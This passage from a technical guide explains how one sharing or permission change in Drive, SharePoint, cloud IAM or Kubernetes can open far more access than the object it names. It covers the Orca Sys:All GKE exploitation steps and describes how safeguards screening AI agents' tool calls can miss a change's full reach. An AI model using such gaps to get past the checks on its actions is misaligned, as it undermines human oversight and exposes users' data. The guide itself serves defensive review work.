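# Sharing and permission changes that open more than the object they name

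## Why a change to one object can open many

Access control is the set of rules that determine who can read, change or delete something on a computer system. Google Drive and SharePoint apply these rules to files and folders, cloud storage services to stored data, and code-hosting sites like GitHub to repositories, which hold a software project's files and their history. People change the rules constantly, for example by sharing a folder with a colleague or making a private repository public. A change usually names one object, but its effect often reaches much further, because permission on a folder normally extends to everything in it and because the recipient may be a group of hundreds.

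Mistakes that grant too much access tend to last, because the people who gain it usually have no reason to notice, whereas people wrongly shut out will complain. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) lists misconfigured access control among the main causes of data breaches in web applications. In the typical case it describes, someone cannot get at something they need, an administrator changes the rules under time pressure, and any surplus access remains until a permission review, a test attack or a real breach exposes it.

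### The terms, in one shared folder

Suppose a company's accounts department keeps a folder named Audit. Opening it shows 12 files and 3 subfolders, but those subfolders contain more subfolders, and the whole tree holds 1,840 files. Forty people can already read all of them. The head of the department now gives a group of 250 people, including those 40, read access to Audit.

The group is a *principal*, which is anyone or anything that can receive access, such as a person, a group, a service account (an identity that belongs to a program), or a built-in category like "everyone". A *resource* is anything that access can apply to, such as a file, a storage object, a project or a repository. Audit is a *container*, a resource that holds other resources. The department head creates a *grant* by pressing the share button. A grant is a recorded rule that lets a principal perform certain actions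 on a resource. Microsoft's guidance on SharePoint permissions describes this record as an entry in an access control list. The entry pairs a principal with a set of rights, and if the principal is a group, every member gets those rights.

The folder's grant covers all 1,840 files through *inheritance*, the rule that a grant on a container also applies to its contents. In SharePoint, files inherit permissions by default and stop only when they get permissions of their own. In Drive, according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, access to a folder means at least the same access to everything beneath it, except subfolders that someone has closed off.

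*Effective access* is what a principal can do once all grants, inherited grants, denials and overriding settings are applied. It can differ a great deal from the list of grants on record. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Drive, YouTube, Calendar and other Google services, which has separate requests for recorded grants and effective access. A Read request returns the stored entries. An Expand request follows the references in those entries, for instance from a document to its parent folder, and returns the full set of users and groups with access. On such a system, 250 people could be able to open a spreadsheet deep inside Audit even if the spreadsheet's own list had no viewers.

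How grants and denials combine depends on the system. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses a common approach, in which a request succeeds if and only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. In XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, a policy author can instead let permission override denial, or let the first applicable rule decide. So a denial that protects a sensitive subfolder on one system may have no effect on another.

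### New access as a set difference

The traditional picture of access control is a matrix with a row for each principal and a column for each resource, where each cell holds the permitted actions. Sharing Audit fills in cells. *New access* is every combination of principal, resource and action that the system allows after the change and did not allow before it.

```
new access = {(principal, resource, action) allowed after}
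           − {(principal, resource, action) allowed before}
```

The idea dates back to at least 2005, when *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues) described an administrator who hurriedly edits a policy because the company has published something sensitive on a public web page. The edit fixes the page, but nobody knows what else it changed. The paper proposes showing the administrator every request that the old policy refused and the new one permits. In its example, a careless author adds teaching assistants to a university's grading policy by giving them the same rights as faculty. Comparing the two policies reveals eight changes that newly grant access. Four of them concern external grades, for which faculty are supposed to take final responsibility. Seeing those grades in the list is enough to make a reader suspicious,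 even if no one had written a rule beforehand that assistants must not access them.

Xiang and colleagues define the impact of a change in nearly the same way, but they also count requests that used to succeed and now fail. Those failures matter to people who lose access they need, but they don't give anyone new access.

For Audit the sum is short. After the change 250 people can read 1,840 files, which makes 460,000 person-file pairs. Before it, 40 people could read the same files, which makes 73,600. If none of the other 210 could reach any of the files by another route, the new read access is

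```
210 × 1,840 = 386,400 person-file pairs
```

The person who made the change saw one group name and fifteen entries in a folder.

Each type of action needs its own count. If the department head had given the group the right to edit, and the 40 who already had access could previously only read, all 250 members, including those 40, would have gained the ability to alter all 1,840 files. That would add 460,000 combinations of person and file to the new read access.

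### Where the extra pairs come from

A single change can open so much partly because the recipient can be a group. One name in the sharing dialog stood for 250 people. A group can also contain other groups, so checking whether someone belongs to it may require following a long chain of memberships, as Pang and colleagues note. Membership also changes over time, so a new employee who joins this group next month gains access to 1,840 files even though nobody has changed the folder's sharing settings.

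The object's contents supply the larger factor. An estimate based on the 12 files on the screen would give 2,520 new person-file pairs for the 210 newcomers, but the actual number is about 153 times as large. There are still good reasons to grant access to containers. Microsoft advises users to share a folder instead of its files, because sharing 10,000 files one by one creates 10,000 separate sets of permissions, twice the recommended maximum for a document library. Sharing the folder adds only one set, but it also hides how many files the change opens.

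A change can also expose material that the main view of an object does not show. A code repository looks like a list of current files, but GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that making it public also lets everyone see the history and logs of Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. Those logs can include the name of another repository in the same organisation if a job borrowed its instructions from there. A 2022 leak of gun-permit data, which Xiang and colleagues cite, had a related cause. A government website restricted access to a workbook in Tableau, a data-display program, but not to the workbook's sheets, and the public could reach the underlying records through them. In the Audit example, the count of 1,840 includes only files, not earlier versions or anything else that may come along with them.

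Finally, a grant on a container covers files that people add later. In Microsoft's example, someone shares a folder and then adds 75,000 files, which all inherit the folder's permissions. If a folder will need its own permissions, Microsoft recommends sharing it while it is empty, because SharePoint does not let a folder with more than 100,000 items stop inheriting its parent's permissions. A count of the files opened at the moment of sharing would then be zero. Every 100 files that the department adds to the Audit folder from now on will create another 21,000 pairs that would not exist without the grant to the group.

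The definition can cover resources created later if it treats a resource that does not exist yet as one that nobody can read. Xiang and colleagues take this approach. In one published configuration of Drupal, a system for managing websites, an administrator added two database files and a rule to block public access to them. The rule matched names ending in ".sql" but did not cover a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", a dump that contained user data and administrator accounts. Anonymous visitors' requests for that file went from "not found" to "allowed".

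### Removing a restriction

A change can open many files without adding a grant. Suppose 300 of the 1,840 files are in a subfolder named Payroll, and years ago somebody turned off inheritance for it and gave the original 40 people direct access. Sharing Audit with the group would then open only the other 1,540 files to the 210 newcomers, which makes 323,400 pairs of person and file. The group's grant on Audit would be on record but have no effect on Payroll. A grant like this, which another setting overrides until that setting is removed, is a *suppressed grant*. Turning inheritance back on would open Payroll to the newcomers, with no new grant.

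In Drive, the setting is a single true-or-false field, inheritedPermissionsDisabled. According to Google, changing it back to false restores the inherited permissions. For Payroll, this would open the remaining 63,000 pairs. Because the edit includes no principal, a reviewer checking for new recipients would find none and might take it for housekeeping. The set difference catches the change because it is based on what people can do before and after, regardless of how the change was worded.

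### When an agent makes the change

Here, an *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, some of which may change permissions. The problem described so far is worse when an agent makes the change, mainly because the call contains so little information. According to Google's *Method* page for permissions.create, the Drive operation that adds a grant, a request identifies one file, folder or shared drive and the permission to create. A successful reply contains the new permission and nothing about the items it opened. A tool built on this operation can easily reduce the reply to the word "success". The head of the accounts department might remember that those items include payroll files, but an agent has only the information from its instructions and earlier tool calls.

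Those earlier calls often list only a folder's top level. Many agents reach Drive through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The folder-listing tool in Glama's *Google Drive MCP Tools*, a copy of an open-source server's code, returns only items whose immediate parent is that folder, by default 100 to a page. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server* also has a tool that lists a folder's "immediate contents". Either tool would return fifteen entries for Audit. To find all 1,840, the agent would have to repeat the call for every subfolder at every level, and a request like "share the Audit folder with the group" gives it no particular reason to do so.

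The same lack of information affects a *safeguard*, a check outside the agent that inspects a proposed tool call and can allow, narrow, hold or refuse it. In one test record from *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent working in ownCloud, a file-sharing service, lists two folders to a depth of one level, then proposes a public link to a single document, with no password or expiry date. The safeguard allows the call because the user's stored instructions approve this kind of link to this exact document. That seems right, partly because the path leads to a file. A call to share a folder could have had the same five fields, and none of them would have shown how many files the link would open.

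Telling an agent to be careful does not shrink the set either. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses "blast radius" for what one mistake can reach before a new authorization decision intervenes, and argues that it depends on what the agent is effectively able to do, whatever warnings its prompt contains. An agent told to be careful can still create 386,400 pairs in one call if it is able to share Audit.

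Some vendors limit agents' ability to change sharing. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* lists a tool for reading a file's permissions but none named for sharing, and Google's servers for agents prompt a person to approve sensitive actions, including sharing. This helps with agents that use those servers. Other agents can do more. Workato's examples of user requests include sharing a presentation with a colleague and giving her edit access. Human approval is also limited, because a person who sees only the folder's name and the group's name is in much the same position as the department head was.

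### The order of the work

To judge such a change, a reviewer first needs to know who will receive access, because opening something to anyone on the internet calls for more care than opening it to a group of 250. The reviewer then needs to know the platform's rules, which determine what the grant or lifted restriction opens, and what the newly opened items contain, because one payroll file could do more harm than 386,400 pairs involving only canteen menus. The reviewer can then compute the difference between access before and after the change and decide whether to make the change, narrow it or refuse it. If the change goes ahead, someone still has to check that its actual effect matches the computed one and be ready to withdraw it.

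## Working out who the change admits

A grant usually identifies its recipient by one short name, such as an email address, a group or the word "everyone". The reviewer has to work out which accounts that name covers, and the number of entries in a policy doesn't show how many there are. In Google Cloud, an allow policy (the list of grants attached to one resource) can hold up to 1,500 principals. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies*, each appearance of a group or domain counts as one principal toward that limit, however many members it has.

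### Built-in categories

The largest recipients are *broad built-in principals*, categories that the platform provides without an administrator listing their members. The table covers the main ones on Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and its storage service S3, SharePoint, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The definitions are current as of October 2026, and vendors can change them.

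| Name | Who is in it | Easily mistaken for | Can an outsider get in by opening a free account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud allUsers | Anyone on the internet, signed in or not | All users in the company | No account needed |
| Google Cloud allAuthenticatedUsers | Anyone signed in with a Google Account, and all service accounts | Staff who have signed in | Yes, a Google Account |
| AWS `"*"`, in a rule that allows access | Everyone, including anonymous visitors | Every user in the company's AWS account | No account needed |
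| S3 All Users | Everyone, including anonymous visitors | Every user in the company's AWS account | No account needed |
| S3 Authenticated Users | Anyone with an AWS account | Signed-in users in the company's AWS account | Yes, an AWS account |
| SharePoint Everyone | The organisation's own accounts, plus external users if its settings include them | Employees | Only if the settings include external users and someone has invited that account |
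| SharePoint Everyone except external users | Every account in the organisation that is not external | The team that uses the site | No |
| Kubernetes system:unauthenticated | Every request without credentials | Requests that the system turns away | No account needed |
| Kubernetes system:authenticated, on Google's service | Anyone signed in with a Google Account, and service accounts | Users whom an administrator has approved | Yes, a Google Account |
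| Kubernetes system:authenticated, on Amazon's and Microsoft's services | Identities that the customer has defined | (usually read correctly) | No |

The word "authenticated" causes much of the confusion because it suggests that somebody has vetted the user. According to Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, allAuthenticatedUsers includes anyone with a personal Gmail account, even if they have no connection to any company. The document's summary table also includes accounts from outside identity systems that a customer has connected to Google Cloud, but its detailed description excludes them. This inconsistency hardly matters for keeping strangers out, since they can use Gmail, but a company that relies on allAuthenticatedUsers to let in staff with connected accounts may find that it doesn't work.

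In an AWS policy attached to a resource, a rule that allows access opens the resource to everyone if its Principal field is set to an asterisk. The longer form `{"AWS": "*"}` has the same effect for anonymous users, although it looks limited to AWS customers. Signed-in users from other AWS accounts also need permission from their own account's administrator, but this is a weak barrier because anyone can open an account and administer it. A condition in the rule can limit the asterisk to certain network addresses, and in a rule that denies access an asterisk shuts people out, so a search for the character alone will raise false alarms. AWS has its own test for whether a bucket's policy counts as public.

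S3's two groups belong to an older mechanism, the access control list. The Authenticated Users group includes any AWS account in the world. Binadox's *AWS S3 Security*, a software vendor's blog post, says people often take it to mean the users in their own account, but offers no figures. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* explains that these lists are now off by default, so the group mainly matters for buckets where someone has kept them on or turned them back on. A request can also grant the group access without naming it, through a preset called authenticated-read.

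Whom SharePoint's Everyone group includes depends on a setting that a folder's permissions do not show. An administrator can run a command that gives external users the Everyone "claim", a marker of membership that SharePoint checks when someone asks for a file. Anything shared with Everyone is then open to them too, so two organisations with identical permissions on a folder can admit different people. Microsoft's method for finding what external users can reach starts with creating a free Outlook.com account. Microsoft ties two other SharePoint groups, All Authenticated Users and All Forms Users, to a similar setting.

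"Everyone except external users" keeps outsiders out but can still include a very large number of people. If the company with the Audit folder had 20,000 internal accounts and the department head had picked this category instead of the group of 250, the change would have created 36,726,400 new person-file pairs. Microsoft also adds the category by default to the Members group of a public group site, where "public" means open to the whole organisation, and removes it when the site becomes private. Microsoft suggests that administrators who want to keep the access put the category in a separate permissions group, so a site marked private can still be open to every employee.

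Most of these names are fixed strings, so a safeguard can recognise them in a proposed tool call without looking anything up. It would miss the S3 preset, unless someone had added it to the safeguard's list, and any ordinarily named group that has Everyone except external users as a member. Microsoft's *SharePoint* (2026), a product roadmap entry, describes a report that shows item by item what Everyone and Everyone except external users can reach. The report was still rolling out when the entry was last updated in August.

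### Sys:All and the Google account

The best-documented case of a misread category comes from Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed version of Kubernetes. In January 2024, the cloud security company Orca Security published research on what it called Sys:All.

Kubernetes manages a set of machines called a cluster, and all commands to the cluster go through its API server. The server first works out who sent a request (authentication), then checks what that sender may do (authorization). It puts requests without credentials in the group system:unauthenticated. If the credentials are valid, the server identifies the sender and also adds it to the group system:authenticated, so any permissions an administrator has given that group apply to the sender too.

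Amazon's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services authenticate only identities that the customer has defined, while GKE authenticates any valid Google Account. Orca traces the difference to the way GKE combines Kubernetes permissions with Google Cloud permissions. A Google Cloud administrator can give any Gmail or company account a role in a project, including one with rights over the project's clusters. Any Google Account is therefore a potential user of any cluster, and authorization determines what it can do there. This is safe as long as the system:authenticated group, which includes all these accounts, keeps its default permissions, which cover little beyond general information about the cluster. But if an administrator with hundreds of users to manage attaches a more powerful role to the group to save effort, anyone with a Google Account gets that role.

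Orca first tried this on its own test cluster with default settings. A request without credentials could read some public information, but an interface meant for authenticated users rejected it. The researchers then used Google's OAuth 2.0 Playground, a public page for developers, to get an access token for an ordinary Google Account, and the same request succeeded with the token. One of the group's default permissions also lets users look up their own permissions on the cluster, so an intruder can immediately find out whether an administrator has added any useful permissions.

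The team wrote a short Python script that scanned a known range of internet addresses for GKE clusters and picked out those with custom roles attached to system:authenticated. In a week it covered more than 250,000 active clusters, of which about 1,300 (0.5%) were potentially vulnerable. Of those, 108 allowed immediate compromise, meaning anyone with a Google Account could administer the cluster, list all its stored secrets, or change and delete things throughout it.

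The Hacker News (2024) reported that as many as 250,000 clusters were "estimated to be susceptible". That is the number Orca scanned, about 190 times the 1,300 with a suspect configuration. SecurityWeek's *Orca Flags Dangerous Google Kubernetes Engine Misconfiguration* reported the three figures correctly. The true total across GKE could still be well above 1,300, because Orca estimated that its scan covered only 2% of available clusters. Applying the same rate to all of them would give about 65,000, but that figure is shaky because the scan was not a random sample and Orca doesn't explain where the 2% comes from.

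*How the Sys:All Loophole Allowed Us to Penetrate GKE Clusters in Production*, a follow-up by Yakobi (2024), describes what an outsider could reach at one company listed on NASDAQ, where system:authenticated had full administrator rights. The researchers read the cluster's configuration data and found AWS credentials inside scripts. Those credentials opened S3 buckets, and log files in the buckets contained administrator passwords for several internal systems. A single grant on a Google cluster had thus opened storage on Amazon's cloud. The company would also have had trouble identifying an attacker, because GKE's audit log recorded the visitor as a 21-digit number instead of an email address, and according to Orca only Google can match that number to an account.

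Google responded in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, citing Orca's counts of 1,300 and 108 but giving none of its own. It rated the severity as medium and maintained that the group was working as intended, in the same way as allAuthenticatedUsers. It attributed the mistake to customers, which Orca largely concedes. Google still emailed users who had attached permissions to these built-in groups, added detection rules, and, from GKE version 1.28, blocked new grants of cluster-admin, the role with full control, to system:authenticated, system:unauthenticated and the anonymous user. Orca objected that administrators could still give the groups many other powerful roles. For example, granting them a role that can read every secret in a cluster would also be disastrous.

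GKE versions 1.30.1-gke.1283000 and later partly close that gap with settings that disable all grants to these groups except the defaults, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*. An administrator has to turn the settings on, and doing so for an existing cluster does not delete grants already there. Google now advises against giving any role to system:authenticated, which it considers not meaningfully different from system:unauthenticated because anyone can create a Google Account.

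The Center for Internet Security, which publishes widely used configuration standards, gives the same advice in its GKE benchmark. Tenable's *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated* reproduces the item, which allows only three default grants: system:basic-user, system:discovery and system:public-info-viewer. It recommends checking whether the cluster depends on any others, then replacing them with grants to a group that the customer defines. The check matters because several products that Google lists, including the Rancher dashboard, use such grants on purpose.

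### Who can use a sharing link

Drive and SharePoint also let people share by link, and the person who makes the link chooses from broadly three audiences. A link for named people works only for accounts on a list, so forwarding it to somebody else does not let that person in. A link for people in the organisation works for any internal account that has the address. It could therefore admit the whole organisation, although in SharePoint each person gains access only when they open the link.

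A link for "anyone" needs no sign-in. Having the address is enough to open the folder, and the platform doesn't identify who is using it, so "anyone with the link" has no member list. The department head might email such a link for Audit to three auditors, but any of them could forward it or paste it into a web page, which would let more people in without changing the folder's permissions. An outsider has to obtain the address first, so the link is somewhat safer than a grant to allUsers on a resource whose address is easy to guess, but neither limits who could get access.

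The default audience may be the widest one. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), a presentation by two Microsoft product managers, lists a default sharing option of "everyone" among the common causes of oversharing in SharePoint. A person who accepts the default has chosen an audience without looking at it. An agent can do the same by leaving an optional field out of a tool call, so the reviewer should look up what value the platform uses when the field is missing.

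### Expanding groups and counting people

For an ordinary group, the reviewer needs the full list of members, including members of any groups inside it. The procedure is short:

```
expand(principal):
    if it is a single account:            return that account
    if its members cannot be listed:      return UNBOUNDED
    otherwise:                            expand every member not yet visited

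and combine the results
```

The procedure skips members it has already visited so that it doesn't run forever if two groups contain each other. When it combines the results, it counts each account once and treats the whole as unbounded if any part is.

Suppose the group that received Audit shows 12 members: 10 people and 2 other groups. One of those groups has 150 people and the other has 110, with 20 people in both. The total is 270, or 250 without the duplicates, but a reviewer who stopped at the first screen would have counted 12.

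The next step is to separate insiders from outsiders. Suppose 243 of the 250 are employees and 7 work for an outside accounting firm and had no access before. Those 7 account for 12,880 of the 386,400 new pairs, a small share that may deserve most of the reviewer's attention. Email addresses are only a first guess, because a contractor may have a company address and an employee may have joined the group with a personal one. The organisation's directory is a better source because it records which accounts are guests. Service accounts also need to be sorted into insiders and outsiders, and a program run by a supplier counts as an outsider even if its account name looks harmless.

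Some recipients also include more people than their names suggest. A grant to a Google Workspace domain, for example, covers every account under the same customer number, including those in secondary domains. If a company buys a smaller firm and adds that firm's domain as a secondary domain, a grant to the company's own domain also reaches the smaller firm's staff. Google Cloud offers no way to manage the two domains separately.

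On AWS, a grant to another company's account lets that company's administrators choose which of their users get the access. The reviewer cannot see whom they choose and should assume that any user in that company could have access. A grant can also name a role, which is an identity that other principals can temporarily take on. The reviewer has to read the role's trust policy to find out who can take it on. If that policy contains an unrestricted asterisk, a grant to that one role is a grant to everyone.

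The reviewer should then record the result as "unbounded", not as a number. A tool that asks for the members of allAuthenticatedUsers may get back an empty list or an error. If it treats that as zero people and multiplies by 1,840 files, it will report that a change with unbounded reach opens nothing. The same rule applies when a membership list exists but the reviewer's account lacks permission to read it, at least until someone with that permission supplies it. For "Everyone except external users", the number of internal accounts in the directory gives an upper limit.

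### Membership after the grant

Any count of people is correct only for the day it is made, and the people who control membership are often not the ones who made the grant. Google Cloud's *Configure Google Groups for RBAC* presents this as a convenience for GKE, because Workspace administrators maintain the groups elsewhere and cluster administrators don't need detailed information about users. It also has a security benefit, since removing a departing employee from a group ends that person's access through it. But somebody who has never heard of a cluster can then admit people to it. The reviewer should therefore record the count, who can add members to the group, and whether people can add themselves.

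Microsoft recommends replacing the built-in SharePoint categories with groups in Entra, its directory service. These include dynamic groups, where a rule selects the members from details such as their department. A reviewer can read a group's member list, but a dynamic group's list changes whenever those details do, so a transfer between departments can give someone access to a folder without anyone editing the folder or the group.

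A single settings change can admit many people at once. Giving external users the Everyone claim opens to them every item that anybody has ever shared with Everyone, and adding a secondary domain gives its users every existing grant made to the company's main domain. Creating a role can also restore access that a deleted role had. If an AWS policy has an asterisk in its Principal field and a condition that matches the deleted role's name, a new role with that name receives the old one's access as soon as somebody creates it. This doesn't happen if the policy names the role directly in the Principal field, because AWS then stores the role's unique identifier.

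## Sharing a folder in Google Drive

Google Drive stores files either in a person's My Drive, where each file has an individual owner, or in a shared drive, which owns everything in it, usually on behalf of a team. In both, anyone with access to a folder now has at least the same access to everything inside it, a rule Google calls *expansive access*. For example, a colleague who can read a folder can also be allowed to edit one spreadsheet inside it, but nobody can stop her from reading that spreadsheet while she can still read the folder.

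The one exception is a *limited-access folder*, which does not inherit permissions from the folder above it. Only its owner and people added to it directly can open it. In a shared drive, the drive's managers can always open it too. According to Google, people with access to the parent folder can see that the limited-access folder exists but not what is in it.

Suppose a building firm keeps a folder named Tenders in My Drive, with 1,000 files. Sixty of them are in a limited-access subfolder named Disputes, and the other 940 are in Tenders itself and 23 ordinary subfolders. The firm wants to give a group of 30 people read access to Tenders. Sharing it would open the 940 files to the group and also show them that Disputes exists. A more revealing folder name, such as "Redundancies, spring 2027", could do harm by itself.

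If Tenders were in a shared drive and the firm made someone a manager of that drive, that person could also open Disputes, for a total of 1,000 files instead of 940.

### How the rule changed

My Drive used to allow finer exceptions. The owner of a shared folder could lower a colleague's role on a single file in it, or remove her from that file, and click "Update item only". Two people could then open the same folder and see different lists of files, and finding out who could read what meant checking every file.

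Google replaced this model in stages. In February 2025, it made limited-access folders generally available and gave developers a year to prepare for the new rule (Google, 2025). On 22 September 2025, it withdrew "Update item only" (Google, *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). A user who wants to withhold a single file now has to put it in a limited-access folder. CloudM's software, which moves companies' files into Drive, automatically puts each file that is more private than its parent folder in its own "wrapper" folder.

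People had already restricted some files and folders under the old model. Google's *Migration update on restricted access items*, published on 7 April 2026, announced that Google would convert them all to limited access without changing who could open them. Personal accounts came first, and organisations followed from 9 or 16 April, depending on their release schedule. According to the University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive*, Google has finished the conversion.

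It is less clear when Google began refusing old-style requests from programs. Its original target was February 2026. But AODocs, whose document-management software runs on Drive, told customers in its notice *Required Google Update* to expect the switch from 15 May, and was still pressing Google for a later date. Some copies of Google's guide to sharing still describe removing inherited access from a single file in My Drive. A reviewer in October 2026 should assume that the new rule applies and can confirm it by using a program to try to delete an inherited permission from a harmless test file. If the program gets an error, Google is enforcing the rule there.

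The conversion also left some single files with limited access, a setting that users cannot apply to files themselves. The University of Michigan warns that these files are hidden from people who have access only to the parent folder, and that once someone removes the setting from a file, nobody can restore it. Typing `owner:me is:limitedaccess` into Drive's search bar finds limited-access items, but only those the searcher owns. Each item in a shared My Drive folder belongs to whoever created it, according to the university, so one person's search may miss some limited-access items in the folder and its subfolders.

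### The fields a program needs

Programs use Drive through the Drive API, a set of requests with documented fields. Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for files, treats a folder as a type of file, so folders have most of the same fields as other files.

| Field | What it records | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| inheritedPermissionsDisabled | Whether the item ignores its parent's permissions | Converted single files have limited access too, so folders are not the only items to check |
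| permissionDetails[].inherited | Whether a permission comes from a parent folder | In My Drive, it does not identify which folder |
| capabilities.canListChildren | Whether the account making the request can list a folder's contents | Says nothing about other accounts, and is always false for files |
| writersCanShare | Whether editors can change the item's sharing | Empty for items in shared drives |
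| enforceExpansiveAccess | Whether a request should follow the new rule (this is a request parameter, not a property of a file) | Deprecated since 25 February 2026 |

If a person can see a limited-access folder's name but cannot open it, her permission on that folder still lists her role as "reader". Only the `view` field, set to "metadata", shows that she cannot see the contents. A program that checks only roles will wrongly treat her as having access. Google says one way to give her access is to "update the role to reader or higher". On that wording, a request that sets her role to "reader" could open the folder to her, even though her listed role would not change.

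The same guide probably has an error in its description of canListChildren. It describes the field as false when someone has removed the account's access by setting inheritedPermissionsDisabled to false. Setting inheritedPermissionsDisabled to true removes access, as the guide explains a few paragraphs earlier.

The writersCanShare field corresponds to a checkbox labelled "Editors can change permissions and share". Clearing the checkbox stops editors from sharing the file directly, but since 22 September 2025 it no longer protects a file whose owner has put it in a shared folder. Any later change to the folder's access now also applies to the file, whereas previously this happened only if the file's owner made the change. Google planned to apply limited access to items that already had the checkbox cleared on 8 October 2025, but not to items where someone cleared it later. So when someone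 shares a folder, the new access can apply to one file with writersCanShare set to false and not to another. A program has to check inheritedPermissionsDisabled to tell the two apart.

The enforceExpansiveAccess parameter let developers try the new rule early. When it was set to true, My Drive rejected requests to delete an inherited permission or to lower someone's role below the inherited one. Google has since deprecated the parameter for all permission requests and tells developers to use limited-access folders. Under the new rule, if a script or agent shares a folder with a group and then tries to remove the group from one sensitive file, the second request fails and the group keeps its access to the file. The safe order is to move the file into a limited-access folder before sharing anything.

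### Walking the tree

*Enumeration* means listing every resource and principal that a change would affect. For a Drive folder, a program finds the resources by walking down the tree:

```
walk(folder):
    repeat:
        request the next page of the folder's immediate contents
        for each item on the page:
            if inheritedPermissionsDisabled is true:
                record the item as closed and go no further into it
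            otherwise:
                record the item
                if it is a folder: walk(item)
    until the reply has no nextPageToken
```

The request is files.list, which returns up to 1,000 items per page. Google warns that a page may hold fewer items than the program asked for, so the list ends only when nextPageToken is missing. In a shared drive the default is at most 100 items per page, so a program that ignores the token can miss most of a large folder. If Drive rejects a token, the program has to start that list again from the first page. People may also add or remove files during a long run, which can change the results.

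By default, files.list includes files in the trash. Many programs filter these out, but a careful count should keep them because other users can still open a file in its owner's trash until someone permanently deletes it. A shortcut only points to a file stored somewhere else, and sharing the folder that holds the shortcut does not move or share that file, so the program should record the shortcut without following it.

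The program then compares each item's current permissions with the proposed one. For each member of the group, it collects every direct or inherited permission that covers that person and takes the highest role that lets them read the contents. If that role is below the proposed one, the change gives the person new access. The file list can include permissions for My Drive items, but only if the account is allowed to share the item. It never includes permissions for shared drive items, so the program has to request those separately.

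For Tenders, the program would need 24 list requests, one for each open folder, if no folder has more than one page of items. If Tenders were in a shared drive, the program would also need at least 965 permission requests, for the 940 files and 25 folders. Running the program on much larger folder trees may soon cost money, because Google plans to start charging later in 2026, after 90 days' notice, for API use above daily thresholds.

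Suppose 4 of the 30 people in the group can already read Tenders, and the other 26 cannot read any of the 940 files. The new read access is

```
26 × 940 = 24,440 person-file pairs
```

Expansive access also lets a reviewer who has no time to check permissions file by file calculate an upper limit by multiplying the number of people who lack access to the top folder by the number of open files. The result can be too high if some of those people already have direct access to particular files, but it can't be too low as long as the walk found every file.

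### Lists that come back short

A walk can miss files without producing an error, for example when the account can see a limited-access folder's name but cannot open the folder. Google confirms that a request for such a folder's contents always returns an empty list, just as it would for an empty folder, so the program should check canListChildren first. If it is false, the folder's contents belong to the *unlisted remainder*, the items a change would affect that the account cannot see or count. Even the owner of Tenders could have this problem if a colleague created Disputes and never added the owner to it directly.

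The app's authorization can also hide files. When someone connects an app to Drive, the app asks for an OAuth scope, which sets what it may do on that person's behalf. Google defines the drive.file scope as covering only "the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". An app with this scope can still call files.list, but nothing in the documented response indicates that the scope has left files out. In the Google Groups post *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive*, a developer using this scope found that files.list returned only the folders that the same script had created.

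One forum post is weak evidence, but it agrees with Google's definition. The situation is probably common, because Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* encourages developers to use drive.file instead of broader scopes. The narrow scope is a sensible precaution in most respects, but it becomes a problem when an app creates a folder, other people add files the app cannot see, and the app then has to judge what sharing the folder would give people access to.

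A request can also leave out shared drives. Google's *Implement shared drive support* says that `files.list` returns nothing from shared drives unless the request sets both `supportsAllDrives` and `includeItemsFromAllDrives` to true. Even then, the default search covers only files "that the user has accessed". To search one whole shared drive, the program should also set `corpora` to "drive" and supply the drive's ID. Searching all shared drives at once is less reliable because Drive may not search everything, in which case the reply contains `incompleteSearch: true`.

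The table shows what four different walks through Tenders would find. The last row assumes that Tenders is in a shared drive.

| How the program makes the walk | Files found outside Disputes | Files found in Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can open every folder, with full Drive scope | 940 | 60 |
| An account that can read Tenders but not Disputes, with full Drive scope | 940 | 0 |
| An app with the drive.file scope that has used 12 of the open files | 12 | 0 |
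| A request without the shared-drive parameters | 0 | 0 |

The first walk opens Disputes separately to count its contents, although sharing Tenders would not give access to Disputes. The app in the third walk would predict 312 new person-file pairs instead of 24,440. For a shared drive, running the walk as a manager is the simplest safeguard against hidden folders, because managers can open every limited-access folder.

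### Changes that do not look like sharing

Moving a file into a shared folder gives it that folder's permissions, and moving a folder does the same for everything inside it except items with limited access. If somebody moved a folder of 200 draft bids into Tenders after the firm had shared Tenders, all 30 people in the group could read the drafts. That would add 6,000 person-file pairs if none of them had access before. The request to Drive is a file update that specifies the item and its new parent but no recipient, so a safeguard that inspects only permission requests will miss it. To catch the change, the safeguard would have to look up who has access to the destination.

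Copying a file can have a similar effect. If a copy request does not specify a folder, Drive puts the copy in the source file's folder, provided the account can see that folder. If an agent copies a document from Tenders and adds confidential notes to the copy, the whole group may therefore be able to read them.

Deleting a folder in a shared drive can expose the name of a limited-access folder inside it. If a content manager deletes the outer folder but hasn't been added to the limited-access folder as a content manager, Drive moves the limited-access folder to the top level of the shared drive instead of deleting it. Its contents stay closed, but its name is now visible to people with access to the drive who may never have seen its old location.

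Turning inheritance back on, which would have opened Payroll in the Audit example, can also defeat a program that compares roles. Suppose the firm has shared Tenders with the group, and someone then sets inheritedPermissionsDisabled to false on Disputes. In My Drive the folder's owner can do this, and so can its editors if writersCanShare is true. A safeguard can check whether the account making the request has this power by reading capabilities.canEnableInheritedPermissions. One member of the group, the firm's lawyer, already had direct access to Disputes, so the change opens the folder to the other 29:

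```
29 × 60 = 1,740 person-file pairs
```

Before the change, those 29 people have the role "reader" on Disputes, with `view` set to "metadata". Afterwards they are still readers, but without the "metadata" restriction. A program that compares only the roles will report no new access.

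## Sharing a folder or site in SharePoint and OneDrive

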